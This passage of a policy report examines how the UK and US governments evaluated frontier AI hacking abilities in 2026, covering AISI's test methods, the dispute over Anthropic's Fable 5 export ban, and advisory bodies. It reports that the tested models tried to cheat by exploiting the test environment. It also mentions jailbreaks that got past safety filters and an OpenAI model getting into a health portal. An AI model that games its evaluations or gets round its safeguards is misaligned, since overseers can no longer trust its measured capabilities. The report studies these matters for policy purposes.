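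The fixed computing budget makes the test understate what a model can do. Mythos Preview was still making progress on the range when AISI stopped each run at 100 million tokens. AISI and the security startup Irregular found that recent models can make good use of budgets 10 to 50 times larger than before, whereas older models soon got stuck. A full run with Claude Opus 4.6 cost about $85, so a state or a well-funded criminal group could afford much longer runs.

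AISI also ran its capture-the-flag tests with a simple scaffold, the software that lets a model use tools and keeps it working through a task. A better scaffold can make a large difference. Riegler and colleagues built a pipeline around a very small model, and it found all nine flaws they had planted. Without the hand-built parts, the same model found none or two, depending on how they counted. The experiment was small and had only one target, but it supports their argument that a test measures the model and its software together.

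Some scores may also be too high because the models cheat, for example by exploiting the test environment instead of solving the task. Every model that AISI checked for cheating tried to do it, and The Decoder reported rates from 7.8 per cent of runs for Mythos Preview to 14.1 per cent for GPT-5.4.

A single score cannot show whether these errors cancel out. The lack of defenders in the test probably matters most for a large bank whose security team watches its network around the clock. The range is more like the network of a small company with nobody watching, and for that company the budget cap may make the threat look smaller than it is.

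### The doubling time in the ministers' letter

AISI's most widely read figure was probably the four-month doubling time that Kendall and Jarvis cited in their open letter. They contrasted it with an earlier doubling time of eight months and urged firms to plan for rapid increases over the next year.

AISI's doubling time is based on task length, which is the time a human expert would need for each capture-the-flag task. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. It then works out the task length at which a model succeeds 80 per cent of the time, under a cap of 2.5 million tokens. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 this was 16 minutes. Finally, AISI fits an exponential curve to the results of the best models at each date and calculates the doubling time from its slope.

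If the doubling time is *d* months, growth over a year is 2 to the power 12/*d*:

- With *d* = 8, growth is 2^1.5, or about 2.8 times. A 16-minute task becomes a 45-minute one.
- With *d* = 4, growth is 2^3, or 8 times. The 16 minutes become just over two hours.

Halving the doubling time therefore nearly triples a year's growth. Over two years the two rates give 8 times and 64 times.

AISI's own estimate, from February 2026, was a doubling time of 4.7 months, or growth of about 5.9 times a year. Rounding to four months raises the growth to eight times a year. The ministers may have had newer evidence, since Mythos Preview had beaten the February trend by a wide margin, but they cited no source for the change and did not describe the tasks. AISI explained the method in May, about a month after the letter.

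Part of the difference between the 4.7-month estimate and "every 8 months previously" comes from AISI revising its view of the same months. AISI published the eight-month estimate in November 2025, but the 4.7-month estimate covers progress since late 2024, so it includes most of the year before that publication. Progress may well have sped up too, as AISI believes.

The letter's readers mostly saw the figure without this context. Computer Weekly's *UK businesses must face up to AI threat, says government* reported the four-month doubling as AISI's finding about "frontier model capabilities". The ministers had also used the figure to project future progress, although AISI wrote in May that its curve was "not a future prediction, nor a fixed law".

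Later estimates mostly support a doubling time of four to five months, though doubts about the measure itself are growing. When AISI left out any one model from before Mythos Preview, the doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, which means growth of 5.3 to 7.6 times a year. AISI also calculated a doubling time from a separate set of software tasks from the evaluation group METR, and got 4.2 months, or 4.0 with Mythos Preview included. The similar results from two groups' tasks are decent evidence that the pace is real, at least for software skills.

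But AISI's test is now too easy for the newest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest would take 12. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even under the token cap, so AISI knows that the model's limit is beyond the test's longest tasks but not how far beyond. In May, AISI said it could not tell whether the two newest models had started a faster trend or were a one-off jump.

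AISI's *More compute, more capability* then showed that measured progress depends partly on the token limit AISI sets. Newer models gain more than older ones from a higher limit, so raising it makes progress look much faster. According to The Decoder, AISI also found that newer models did worse than their predecessors on 10 to 30 per cent of the tasks. A minister could therefore correctly quote several different doubling times for the same models. Anyone given one of these figures could usefully ask which tasks it covers, what success rate it assumes and how many tokens the models were allowed.

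### Kimi K3 and the open-weight lag

CAISI has specialised in testing Chinese models. It assessed DeepSeek V3.1 and then Kimi K2 Thinking, which it found only a modest improvement, particularly in cyber and mathematics. In 2026 it assessed GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It warned that anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines can get around the model's safeguards, however strong they are.

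Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. AISI and CAISI published a joint assessment on 23 July. Kimi K3 scored 32 per cent on the exploit benchmark of 41 V8 flaws, against 24 per cent for GLM-5.2, previously the most cyber-capable open-weight model. Kimi K3 averaged 17 steps on "The Last Ones", compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the leading American models.

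Moonshot's Kimi K3 completed 17 steps in July, about the same as the 16 that Claude Opus 4.6 had completed. Opus 4.6 came out in February, so on this one test Moonshot was roughly five months behind the closed models.

The comparison has some weak points, most of which CAISI (2026) listed. Because of how Moonshot hosted the model, the testers could run only some of their cyber tests. CAISI normally combines many tests into an overall score, on a scale where 400 extra points mean ten times the odds of solving a task. Kimi K3's overall score came from the exploit benchmark alone, so its margin of error was wider than for other models. The American models also ran with their safeguards off, so the scores overstate the gap for a criminal choosing between a public American model that may refuse and Kimi K3, which did not refuse.

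This assessment gave officials three things that a company was badly placed to provide. First, it compared Kimi K3 with American models at full strength, which no single American developer could do because it cannot switch off its rivals' filters. Second, it found that Kimi K3's safeguards did not stop the model from attempting attacks. According to Woodward and Rogoyski, Moonshot's own release notes warned users that the model might make unexpected decisions when instructions were ambiguous, which is useful to customers but of little help in judging national security risks. Third, the assessment came out just before Moonshot released the weights, after which nobody could withdraw the model. TechInformed later confirmed the release.

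Nothing in the assessment suggests that either government tried to delay the release, and it is hard to see how they could have. Officials could, however, estimate how long defenders had. In its July study of open-weight models, AISI found that GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed like closed models released four to seven months before them. For most of 2025 the lag had been six to ten months. With a lag of four to seven months, open-weight models would have matched Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 between August and November 2026, making those abilities available to anyone.

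AISI avoided making that forecast. The open models had caught up with the closed models of February, before the April jump, and might take longer to match the jump itself. Kimi K3 produced none of the most serious exploits, which is some evidence for a longer wait. However, open models are cheap to run. At the prices AISI used, a full attempt at "The Last Ones" cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model did not get as far, but an attacker could make dozens of attempts with it for the price of one with Opus.

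### What the NCSC added in March 2026

On 30 March, a week before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the NCSC published an article on why cyber defenders needed to be ready for frontier AI. According to Woodward and Rogoyski's summary, the best public models 18 months earlier had made almost no progress on a realistic simulated attack on a company. By early 2026 the best one completed more than half of the attack, and nearly six times as many steps as the best model had before. A full attempt cost about £65.

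These numbers probably came from AISI's own test. The £65 cost is close to the $85 that AISI gives for a full run with Claude Opus 4.6, and AISI's average of 16 steps out of 32 for that model is consistent with a best result of about half. So an official who read both AISI and the NCSC that spring should not have counted their results as two independent measurements. The two bodies also wrote a joint article, announced in AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, on how AI could help defenders harden their systems, detect and investigate threats, and automate their response.

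The NCSC described where the models fell short as attackers. They did much worse in parts of the attack where they had seen little training data, such as reverse engineering (working out how a program functions without its source code). They also struggled to manage several processes at once. Their attacks were noisy enough that an organisation monitoring its network had a good chance of noticing one, so spending on monitoring was worthwhile even if it could not yet fix every flaw.

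An AI company could have found the first two weaknesses by testing its own model. It would have had more trouble judging how easily the defenders of a real network would notice an attack, because its logs show what the model sent, not what the victim's security team saw. The NCSC can also compare test results with secret intelligence. Its assessment staff combine classified material with industry knowledge, academic work and public sources to give policymakers independent judgements.

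In an earlier forecast running to 2027, the NCSC judged that AI would very probably increase the number and impact of intrusions by improving existing techniques, not by creating new ones. It expected only highly capable states to get the full benefit in the near term, while most other groups adapted commercial and open-source models. The first prediction has held up reasonably well, since the known campaigns still relied on familiar weaknesses. The second looks less reliable now that anyone with enough computing power can run Kimi K3.

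## Who decides which governments may examine a model before release?

AISI can test a new model only if the developer agrees, and in 2026 it also came to need the US government's agreement. In June the Trump administration ordered a process for examining powerful models before their release, and ten days later it used export law to bar foreigners from two of them. In September the administration asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give AISI their new models until American agencies had tested them. The British government got that request reversed in October, but its AI minister would not promise that the change was permanent.

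### The executive order of 2 June 2026

Executive Order 14409 (*Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, Federal Register, 2026) is mostly about defending American computer systems, but Section 3 covers new AI models. In that section, President Trump gave the Treasury, the Department of War (acting through the NSA) and the Department of Homeland Security (acting through CISA, the civilian cyber defence agency) 60 days, until 1 August, to create a secret test and a voluntary framework for developers.

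Clause 3(a) requires the agencies to develop a "classified benchmarking process" for models' advanced cyber capabilities and set a threshold above which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". The order doesn't specify a score or a list of tasks, or give an example of a model that would qualify. The director of the NSA makes the determination, in consultation with the National Cyber Director (who coordinates cyber policy from the White House), the president's science adviser, the head of CISA and others from the Department of War. The wording is unclear about whether the director only sets the threshold or also rules on each model. In practice, whoever controls a secret test and its threshold probably also decides which models are covered. The agencies must consult the Commerce Department, which houses CAISI, when they design the process, but the order doesn't list Commerce among those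 consulted on the determination.

Keeping the benchmark secret makes it harder for developers to train a model to score just under the threshold and for adversaries to learn which skills worry the NSA. But outside researchers cannot check whether the threshold makes sense unless the agencies share their assessments, which the order allows "as appropriate".

Under clause 3(b), participating developers can ask the government whether a model still in development is a covered one. They can give the government access to a covered model for up to 30 days before they release it to "other trusted partners", with protections for confidentiality and intellectual property. They can also work with officials to choose those partners, who get the model early so that they can protect critical infrastructure. Because the 30 days end when the partners get the model, the government may have it for much longer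 than a month before the public does. According to the lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), a rejected draft from May had allowed up to 90 days, and some people in the industry had wanted 14.

The order provides no criteria for choosing trusted partners, as the law firm A&O Shearman's *Trump administration issues executive order on AI and cybersecurity* points out. The White House had already been making such choices informally. In April, when around 50 organisations had Mythos, it rejected Anthropic's plan to give access to roughly 70 more companies. According to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, this was partly because officials thought Anthropic was short of computing power and feared that more users would limit the government's own access. The order also does not mention allied governments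 or their testing institutes, so officials could treat AISI as a trusted partner or leave it out.

Clause 2(d) gave the Treasury secretary 30 days to form an "AI cybersecurity clearinghouse" with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure that volunteer. Its job is to keep organisations from duplicating or disrupting each other's scans for software flaws, confirm that the flaws are real, prioritise repairs and help distribute them. If enough companies take part, it could also give officials a running count of the flaws AI models are finding, which no single company can supply.

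In clause 3(c), Trump stated that nothing in Section 3 authorises "a mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for new models. But the clause applies only to that section. Section 5 preserves departments' existing legal powers, which include the Commerce Department's power over exports.

### The export directive of 12 June

Anthropic released two versions of the same model on 9 June. Mythos 5, which had fewer safeguards, went only to selected partners. Fable 5 went on general sale with filters meant to block dangerous requests about hacking. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, then found a jailbreak, or a way past some of these filters, and told Anthropic.

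According to *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026), Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, mentioned the finding to White House officials on 11 June during a call on another subject. They suggested that he take it to Scott Bessent, the Treasury secretary, who was leading the administration's response to Mythos because of the threat to the financial system. Jassy spoke to Bessent the same day.

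At 1 p.m. on 12 June, officials gave Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down, according to a company source cited in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026). Anthropic did not do so. Soon after 5 p.m. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, sent the letter requiring a licence for access by any foreign person, including Anthropic's own employees. The company had no way to check its users' nationality, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched off both models for everyone.

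Lutnick used export law in a new way. Mayer Brown notes that the Commerce Department had long held that using software remotely is not an export, and that Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access. According to an essay published by the Harvard Law Review, it is an open question whether a company exports anything when a foreigner sends a prompt to a model and gets a reply. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued to overturn the directive.

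The directive also took the models away from people using them for defence. Chatham House's *The US government's latest U-turn on Anthropic's Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) noted that the ban covered cyber defenders in partner countries. DiMolfetta's *Parts of NSA lose Mythos 5 access after White House imposes limits* (2026) reported that even parts of the NSA lost access to Mythos 5.

### What evidence the government had

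In his letter, Lutnick gave no basis for the restrictions, according to a Bloomberg story reposted by News Times as *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). Anthropic said in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that officials had given it only verbal evidence. The only document known to have informed the decision is Amazon's report, which is not public.

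Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes the Amazon report. Amazon's researchers had prompted Fable 5 to identify several software flaws, and in one case it wrote code that showed how to exploit the flaw. When Anthropic gave the same tasks to other models, less capable ones, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same flaws. Every model Anthropic tried, including its own small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. If these results are right, the ban did not keep anything in Amazon's report from Chinese hackers, who could have used a Chinese model.

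Katie Moussouris, who runs the firm Luta Security, is the one outside expert who has spoken publicly about the report after reading it. Anthropic sent it to her for assessment before the government imposed the controls. She told Axios that the researchers had asked the sort of questions defenders normally ask, and that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the findings. According to iTnews' *Security leaders say lift export controls for Anthropic's Mythos-class models*, she was one of 42 security leaders who signed an open letter against the controls, and she believed that no other outside expert had read the report. Her view deserves weight, but Anthropic chose her, as it chose the models for the comparison. The other signatories were probably objecting on principle rather than on the evidence.

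Officials gave several reasons for holding back Fable 5. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, said that a trusted partner had found a jailbreak and that Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. An administration official told Axios that any model as capable as Mythos would have to go through the government, so that national security systems could be strengthened first. That requirement would have been a reason to hold back Fable 5 even if nobody had found a jailbreak.

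The spread of Mythos abroad also worried officials. According to Herrera and Nolan, *The Washington Post* reported that the NSA was pressing for emergency export controls before Fable 5 came out. The government had approved a list of 111 organisations for Mythos, and Anthropic then added about 50 more, including a South Korean telecoms company that officials suspected of links to China. A source close to Anthropic said that Anthropic had quickly cut off a telecoms company when the government asked. Semafor reported that officials suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the jailbreak, but Nolan (2026) notes in *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* that nobody has explained how they came to suspect this. Anthropic said that the White House had never raised Chinese access with it.

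Jeffrey Kessler, who runs export controls at the Commerce Department, faced questions about the evidence at a House hearing in July. "It wasn't based on a phone call," he said, according to S&P Global (2026). He said the decision rested on the department's own evaluation of the risks. When a congresswoman asked whether his bureau had done the analysis, he said that this was CAISI's job. He also confirmed that the directive had not gone through a review by other departments and said the law did not require one.

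CAISI's only known verdict makes his answer harder to accept because, by Anthropic's account, its praise for the safeguards covered the original ones as well as the improved ones. CAISI may have advised on something else, such as what the model could do without its filters, but no one has published that advice. Several other important facts are also missing:

- Nobody has established whether the government asked Amazon to test Fable 5. A source told Politico that it had asked for feedback on the model, and Amazon does not discuss such conversations.
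- At least five other companies called officials on 11 and 12 June, according to Axios. Their names and what they said are not public.
- It is not known whether CAISI or the NSA gave Lutnick a written assessment before he signed the letter.
- The secret benchmark was not due until August, so it is unclear what measure, if any, officials used to decide that these models were too dangerous.

Amazon's report most likely gave officials who were already worried about Mythos a reason to act. Jassy had told Bessent that he was concerned about the hacking abilities of all frontier models, but the government restricted only Anthropic's.

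Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* described the result as an arbitrary licensing system, imposed after release and without agreed thresholds. It also suggested that hostility towards Anthropic, which had fallen out with the Pentagon over military use of its models, may have been a motive. Sacks denied the connection. The government's speed would be reasonable if the jailbreak was serious, because a serious flaw in a product with hundreds of millions of users can't wait for a 60-day process. However, the evidence made public so far suggests that the jailbreak was minor.

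Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a think tank, warned that the directive could make AI companies less open with the government about their models. It could also make other companies more careful about what they report. Jassy may not have expected one conversation to lead to a product's removal from the market. An executive in his place might now say less, or might see such a conversation as a way to hurt a competitor.

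### How the models came back

Lutnick relaxed the controls on 26 June so that Mythos 5 could go to a list of approved organisations, which he reserved the right to change "at any time" (Axios, *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*, 2026). He lifted the remaining controls on 30 June, and both models were back on 1 July, though Mythos 5 was available only to approved organisations. Bove (2026), in *Anthropic's AI models are back online after a two-week government standoff*, called this a fragile truce.

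Anthropic had trained a new filter that blocked the technique in Amazon's report more than 99% of the time, but also blocked more harmless coding requests. It also promised the US government earlier access to its models and their safeguards, staff to help with testing, a share of its computing power, and its misuse reports before publication. The US government therefore had a better source of advice after the dispute than before it. Anthropic made no such promises to other governments, though it said it was working with Washington to restore access for its international partners.

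OpenAI went through a milder version of the same process. It showed GPT-5.6 to the government before launch and, at the government's request, released it first to a small group of partners whose names it had shared with officials. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) also reported the request. OpenAI called the limited release a short-term step and, according to Axios, said such reviews were not sustainable.

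The framework meant to replace these improvised arrangements was due by 1 August. The administration has one but declined to make it public. In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that organisations from both the left and the right had written to ask for its release. Taking part in the process is also less voluntary than the order suggests. When Kessler told Congress in July how the government might treat a company that stayed outside it, he said companies now knew that his bureau had "tools at our disposal to limit the dissemination of the models".

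Two proposals from June would have made the next decision easier to check. CNAS (2026) recommended a standing process for the government to collect jailbreak reports centrally, assess their severity and respond accordingly. CAISI and the NSA would also meet developers every month. Anthropic, working with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, proposed scoring severity by how much a jailbreak adds to what existing tools can do, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work an attacker needs to use it, and how easily someone could find it. If Anthropic's tests are right, Amazon's finding would have scored low on the first criterion, since weaker models could do the same work. A company should not be the only judge of its own jailbreaks, but the government could have used the same four criteria.

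### Britain loses access and gets it back

British ministers had treated access as settled. On 16 June, four days after the export directive, a minister told the House of Lords that AISI was one of a handful of organisations that had access to Mythos and Fable before release, according to Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

Anthropic launched the next version, Mythos 5.1, on 1 September without giving it to AISI first. The *Financial Times*, which broke the story, reported that comparable American organisations had received the model. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* said this was the first time AISI had been left out of pre-release testing of an Anthropic model. Anthropic gave no reason. According to TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*, Anthropic gave the EU's cyber security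 agency, ENISA, the older Mythos 5 in the same period.

Henry de Zoete, AISI's director, wrote to Liam Byrne, who chairs the House of Commons Business and Trade Committee, that Anthropic had made clear that no organisation outside the US had access to Mythos 5.1, as ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* reported, so AISI was not being singled out. He added that AISI had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic's new AI models* quoted his assurance that AISI still tested models that represented "industry-wide capability jumps".

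Byrne's committee also had trouble getting access to AISI. In a letter of 7 September, *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he complained that AISI had taken almost two months to answer a request for a meeting and had then offered a date when MPs would be away. Parliament has few other ways to find out which models AISI can examine. In January a minister refused to say whether AISI had received the latest models from OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta, on the grounds that the government gives no running commentary on testing (*Artificial Intelligence*, Parallel Parliament, 2026). Under that policy, MPs could easily miss AISI losing access to a company's models unless a newspaper reported it.

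Later in September, Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from AISI until US authorities had tested them. A British official confirmed this to Bloomberg, according to Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. The two companies had launched Claude Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna on 22 September. The same request may explain the case of Mythos 5.1, since the timing and Anthropic's behaviour fit, but this is not certain.

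The US government's reason was that it wanted to review each model and secure its own systems before partners got access. A senior official told Politico that the developers were "American companies" and that reviewing models first had been the policy for every new frontier model. That policy is hard to reconcile with AISI's early access to Fable 5 and GPT-6 Astra, unless American agencies had finished with those models first.

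There is a case for the American government examining a model first. A model that can find flaws in widely used software can also find them in that government's systems, and the model could leak from every additional organisation that holds it. The unauthorised access to Mythos in the spring and AISI's trouble with agents in its July test gave the White House some grounds for caution.

The British government replied that AI risks "do not stop at national borders" and that it would keep working closely with the US. It had a practical argument too, since AISI had helped test Fable 5's safeguards before launch, which benefited Anthropic and its American customers. Delay also leaves defenders less time. Open-weight models are only four to seven months behind, so a six-week wait would use up between a fifth and a third of the time before anyone can run a model of similar ability.

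On 11 October *The Telegraph* reported that the Trump administration had dropped its request that AI developers not share models. The next day Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI would keep its access to the most powerful models before release. He credited a recent summit with King Charles III, where ministers and technology executives had talked. Reuters got no immediate comment from Trump's spokespeople, OpenAI or Anthropic (*US reverses course on request that AI developers not share models*, The Business Times), so the terms are known only from the British side. When Bloomberg asked whether the agreement would last, Narayan said that a country relying on someone else's technology has to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome" (*UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*, NDTV Profit).

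### What can other governments do?

Most governments have never had AISI's access. They can negotiate for it, but Britain had an unusually strong case because it had the best-funded institute of its kind and three years of working with the companies. A smaller country would have to offer something else, such as language skills, a large market or expertise in one kind of infrastructure. It would also have to show that it can keep a model safe. *Secure Third Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026), from the London defence think tank RUSI, compares kinds of access by the security risks each creates. A government could use this to ask for the least risky access that would still let it answer its question.

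Britain could pass a law requiring developers to submit models before selling them there, instead of requesting access. When an MP asked in July 2025 whether AISI would get statutory powers, the minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025)). If the US government had told a company not to share its model, such a law would force the company to break one government's rules or stay out of the British market.

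Governments can also share the work of testing models. In a January debate reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), a minister told MPs that AISI coordinates the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, whose ten members include the US, the EU, Canada, Australia, Kenya and Singapore. In May 2026 AISI announced an agreement with Australia's AI Safety Institute to collaborate on best practice in testing and to share research findings. Such cooperation spares smaller institutes from developing their own methods, but it does not give them access to the models. If AISI loses access, its partners also lose what they learn about the models through AISI.

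Governments can test open-weight models without anyone's permission. Any government with enough computing power and a few skilled testers can run them as much as its budget allows. Officials would learn what almost any attacker can now do, which matters more to most hospitals and small companies than what Mythos can do. These tests would not give officials early warning of the next jump in capability.

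All of these options work better if a government has its own testers, who can run open-weight models, judge a company's system card and ask an ally useful questions. But Australia learned of OpenAI's breach through a public mailbox, despite having an institute and an agreement with Britain.

### Is dependence on American models a weakness?

Woodward and Rogoyski argued in August that a country relying on another state's AI models can lose access at any time. The June directive was evidence for this, and the September dispute added more. European politicians had drawn the same conclusion in June. Édouard Philippe, a former French prime minister, compared AI to electricity and said that others can unplug infrastructure they control.

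One objection is that the dependence is mutual. CEPA's *Britain Sets AI Safety Standards* notes that governments, industry and researchers rely on AISI's evaluations, and that anyone can use its methods. American companies want their safeguards tested by people who are good at breaking them. This may help explain why the White House reversed its request within weeks. But the White House still made the request, so AISI's usefulness seems more likely to get such requests reversed quickly than to prevent them.

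Both interruptions were short. Fable 5 was unavailable for less than three weeks, and Britain recovered its access about six weeks after the launch of Mythos 5.1. Such an interruption is a nuisance for a testing institute, but it would be much worse for an organisation that relied on one of these models to defend its network and lost it during an attack.

Having a national champion would not have solved the problem in June either, because Anthropic's American customers lost Fable 5 on the same evening as everyone else. A government that built one would still depend on a private company and on the ministers who could order that company to stop, although they would at least be its own ministers.

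Cost is the most serious objection. The British government told the Lords that it was investing £1.6 billion in sovereign AI, with £500 million going directly into British AI companies and £1.1 billion into a hardware plan. Anthropic alone had recently raised $65 billion in one funding round. Britain is not going to match that, and Tom Tugendhat, a former security minister who thinks the country should have put competitive AI ahead of safety, has not shown how it could. A testing institute, computers to run open-weight models, and contracts with more than one developer would cost far less. A country with these would be some months behind when it lost access to the newest models, but it could still judge the models that most attackers can get.

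## How do appointed advisers, task forces and committees work?

Jade Leung was both the Prime Minister's Adviser on AI and AISI's chief technology officer, so the British prime minister could ask her what it meant when Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 without giving it to AISI. Most leaders depend on advisers who read other people's test results, so it matters who picked those advisers and what they are allowed to see.

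Governments keep expert advice available in four main ways. They can hire an adviser, set up a task force of officials, convene a committee of outsiders, or create a panel of experts by law. The table compares one example of each. The example committee is the President's Council of Advisors on Science and Technology (PCAST), which advises the US president, and the example panel is the one the EU created in its AI Act.

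| | UK Prime Minister's Adviser on AI | US Super Intelligence Force | PCAST | EU scientific panel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who appoints? | The prime minister | The president | The president | The European Commission, after an open call |
| Who sits? | One person | Senior officials, with a few outsiders taking part | Up to 24 people, including technology executives | Up to 60 experts with no ties to AI providers |
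| What may they see? | Whatever the prime minister shares, and AISI's results while Leung worked there | Government secrets and what companies report | Mostly public evidence, with secrets only in closed sessions | Public evidence, and company information that the Commission requests for them |
| Is the advice published? | No | The president decides | Normally | The AI Act does not require it |
| Must anyone answer it? | No | No | The president must respond to Congress within a year of a public report | No, but the Commission can investigate after an alert |

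### The prime minister's adviser

Leung helped to set up AISI and then held both of her posts full time. As adviser she worked on public services, national security and economic growth, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026). An adviser in that position can explain a test result to the prime minister, including what the test left out, without waiting for a department to summarise it. Other ministers may still be less careful. The April letter to business leaders, for example, left out AISI's caveat about undefended networks.

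The arrangement also made Leung, a senior member of AISI's staff, the prime minister's main source of advice on AI risk. She was poorly placed to say if AISI's methods were flawed or its budget was too large or too small. The NCSC could offer a second opinion on cyber attacks, but nobody outside government could check what she told the prime minister, because such advice is confidential.

On 23 September 2026 the government announced that Leung would leave both full-time posts at the end of the month for personal reasons. She became vice-chair of AISI and security adviser to the government's AI Taskforce, and took a part-time fellowship at Stanford University's Hoover Institution. The government said it would appoint a new adviser "in due course".

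Leung left the full-time posts at an awkward time, days after Australia learned that an OpenAI model had got into its health portal and less than two weeks before Narayan announced that AISI had regained its access to American models. She still advises the government, so it can draw on her knowledge. But a post held by one person is easy to leave empty, and a successor from outside AISI would need time to learn what she knows.

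### The Super Intelligence Force

President Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on 4 October 2026, five days after AI companies signed the White House Accord. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. The vice-chairs are Andrew Ferguson, who heads the Federal Trade Commission; Emil Michael, the Pentagon's head of research and engineering; and Scott Kupor, who runs the federal personnel office. According to Mint's *From Jay Clayton to Andrew Ferguson*, Clayton and Ferguson are lawyers, Michael was a senior executive at Uber, and Kupor was a managing partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz. None of them made a career in AI research or network defence, so they will need their own advisers.

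Trump's announcement did not explain what authority the group would have, as El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* pointed out, and nothing released at that point gave it a role in enforcing the Accord. According to media reports cited by the Hindustan Times, the group's charter requires it to report to Trump within 120 days on AI risks, cyber security, civil liberties, standards for advanced models and the possible consequences of excessive regulation. The charter also proposes examining whether the law should require AI companies to notify the government of security breaches, hacking incidents and jailbreaks.

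The group adopted the charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, according to *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026), so its report is due in mid-February 2027. By then a Congress with a Democratic majority will have taken office. Trump has already ruled out federal AI regulation, so recommending compulsory reporting would put the group at odds with the president who appointed it. Two House Democrats doubt that the group will achieve much. Lori Trahan said it lacked a durable strategy backed by Congress, and Josh Gottheimer asked whether it was a public relations exercise.

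At the same meeting, the group commissioned PCAST to write a report on AI risk in three areas: cyber security and critical infrastructure, biosecurity, and "model control and accountability". The group did not discuss new laws or rules. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported that the group's leaders had warned AI companies earlier that week that they would not tolerate delayed notification of incidents. The leaders did not say what they would do to a company that notified them late. Michael is to build a system for companies to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. According to CNA, he described progress on standards for AI developers at the November meeting on incident reporting, but the White House account gave no date or penalties.

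Kupor has said the government should be able to check the companies' safety claims. In an interview covered by MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*, he suggested that independent auditors could report to company boards while officials kept the power to verify the results and enforce the law. This would go further than the Accord, under which auditors report only to the company.

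The government would need its own testers to do that, and CAISI is in poor shape. The Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that it gets $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's budget, has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. (The administration has renamed it CAISSI, to fit the president's preferred term for AI.) Two former officials told the AP that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the White House could alter or mute findings. Others think that being closer to the president could bring CAISI more money and attention, which it needs. Both could happen, and outsiders will struggle to tell whether anyone has changed CAISI's findings while it publishes no research.

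In early October Trump also named Clayton AI czar, his lead official on AI. In November Trump removed Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, who was supposed to run a working group on the Accord with Clayton. *How the White House Is Leveling Up Cybersecurity Efforts* (Townhall, 2026) reports that Clayton is filling in until the Senate considers Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer. Under the June executive order, the director of the NSA has to consult the National Cyber Director before deciding what counts as a covered frontier model. Clayton already oversees the intelligence agencies, including the NSA, so for now this consultation takes place within one chain of command.

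### CISA's missing voice

CISA has no known place in the task force. The day after Trump's announcement, Geller (2026) wrote in *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* that CISA was "nowhere to be seen". A month later, experts interviewed for *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) said that without CISA the group could struggle to work with the companies that run critical infrastructure.

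The case for including CISA in the task force is good. CISA is the lead civilian agency for protecting infrastructure, and it runs the government's list of software flaws that attackers are known to be using. It is also writing the rules for a 2022 law that will require infrastructure operators to report serious cyber incidents to it within 72 hours. Andy Ogles, the Republican chair of the House cyber security subcommittee, described CISA's role at a June hearing transcribed in Hendrix (2026), *House Subcommittee on Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Protection Hosts Hearing on AI Security*. CISA is absent while the task force discusses how to get banks and energy companies to report AI-powered attacks, though it will receive many of those reports.

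In the spring, CISA's acting head, Nick Andersen, joined the first White House calls about Mythos but had little influence, a source told Axios (*Trump hobbled top cyber agency just as AI learned to hack*, 2026). Two months after Anthropic announced the model, the White House was still considering whether to give CISA access (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*). Andersen said in June that CISA was ready to take a leading role in carrying out the executive order, according to Cybersecurity Dive. But more than a thousand people had left CISA by then, including many of its specialists in AI security.

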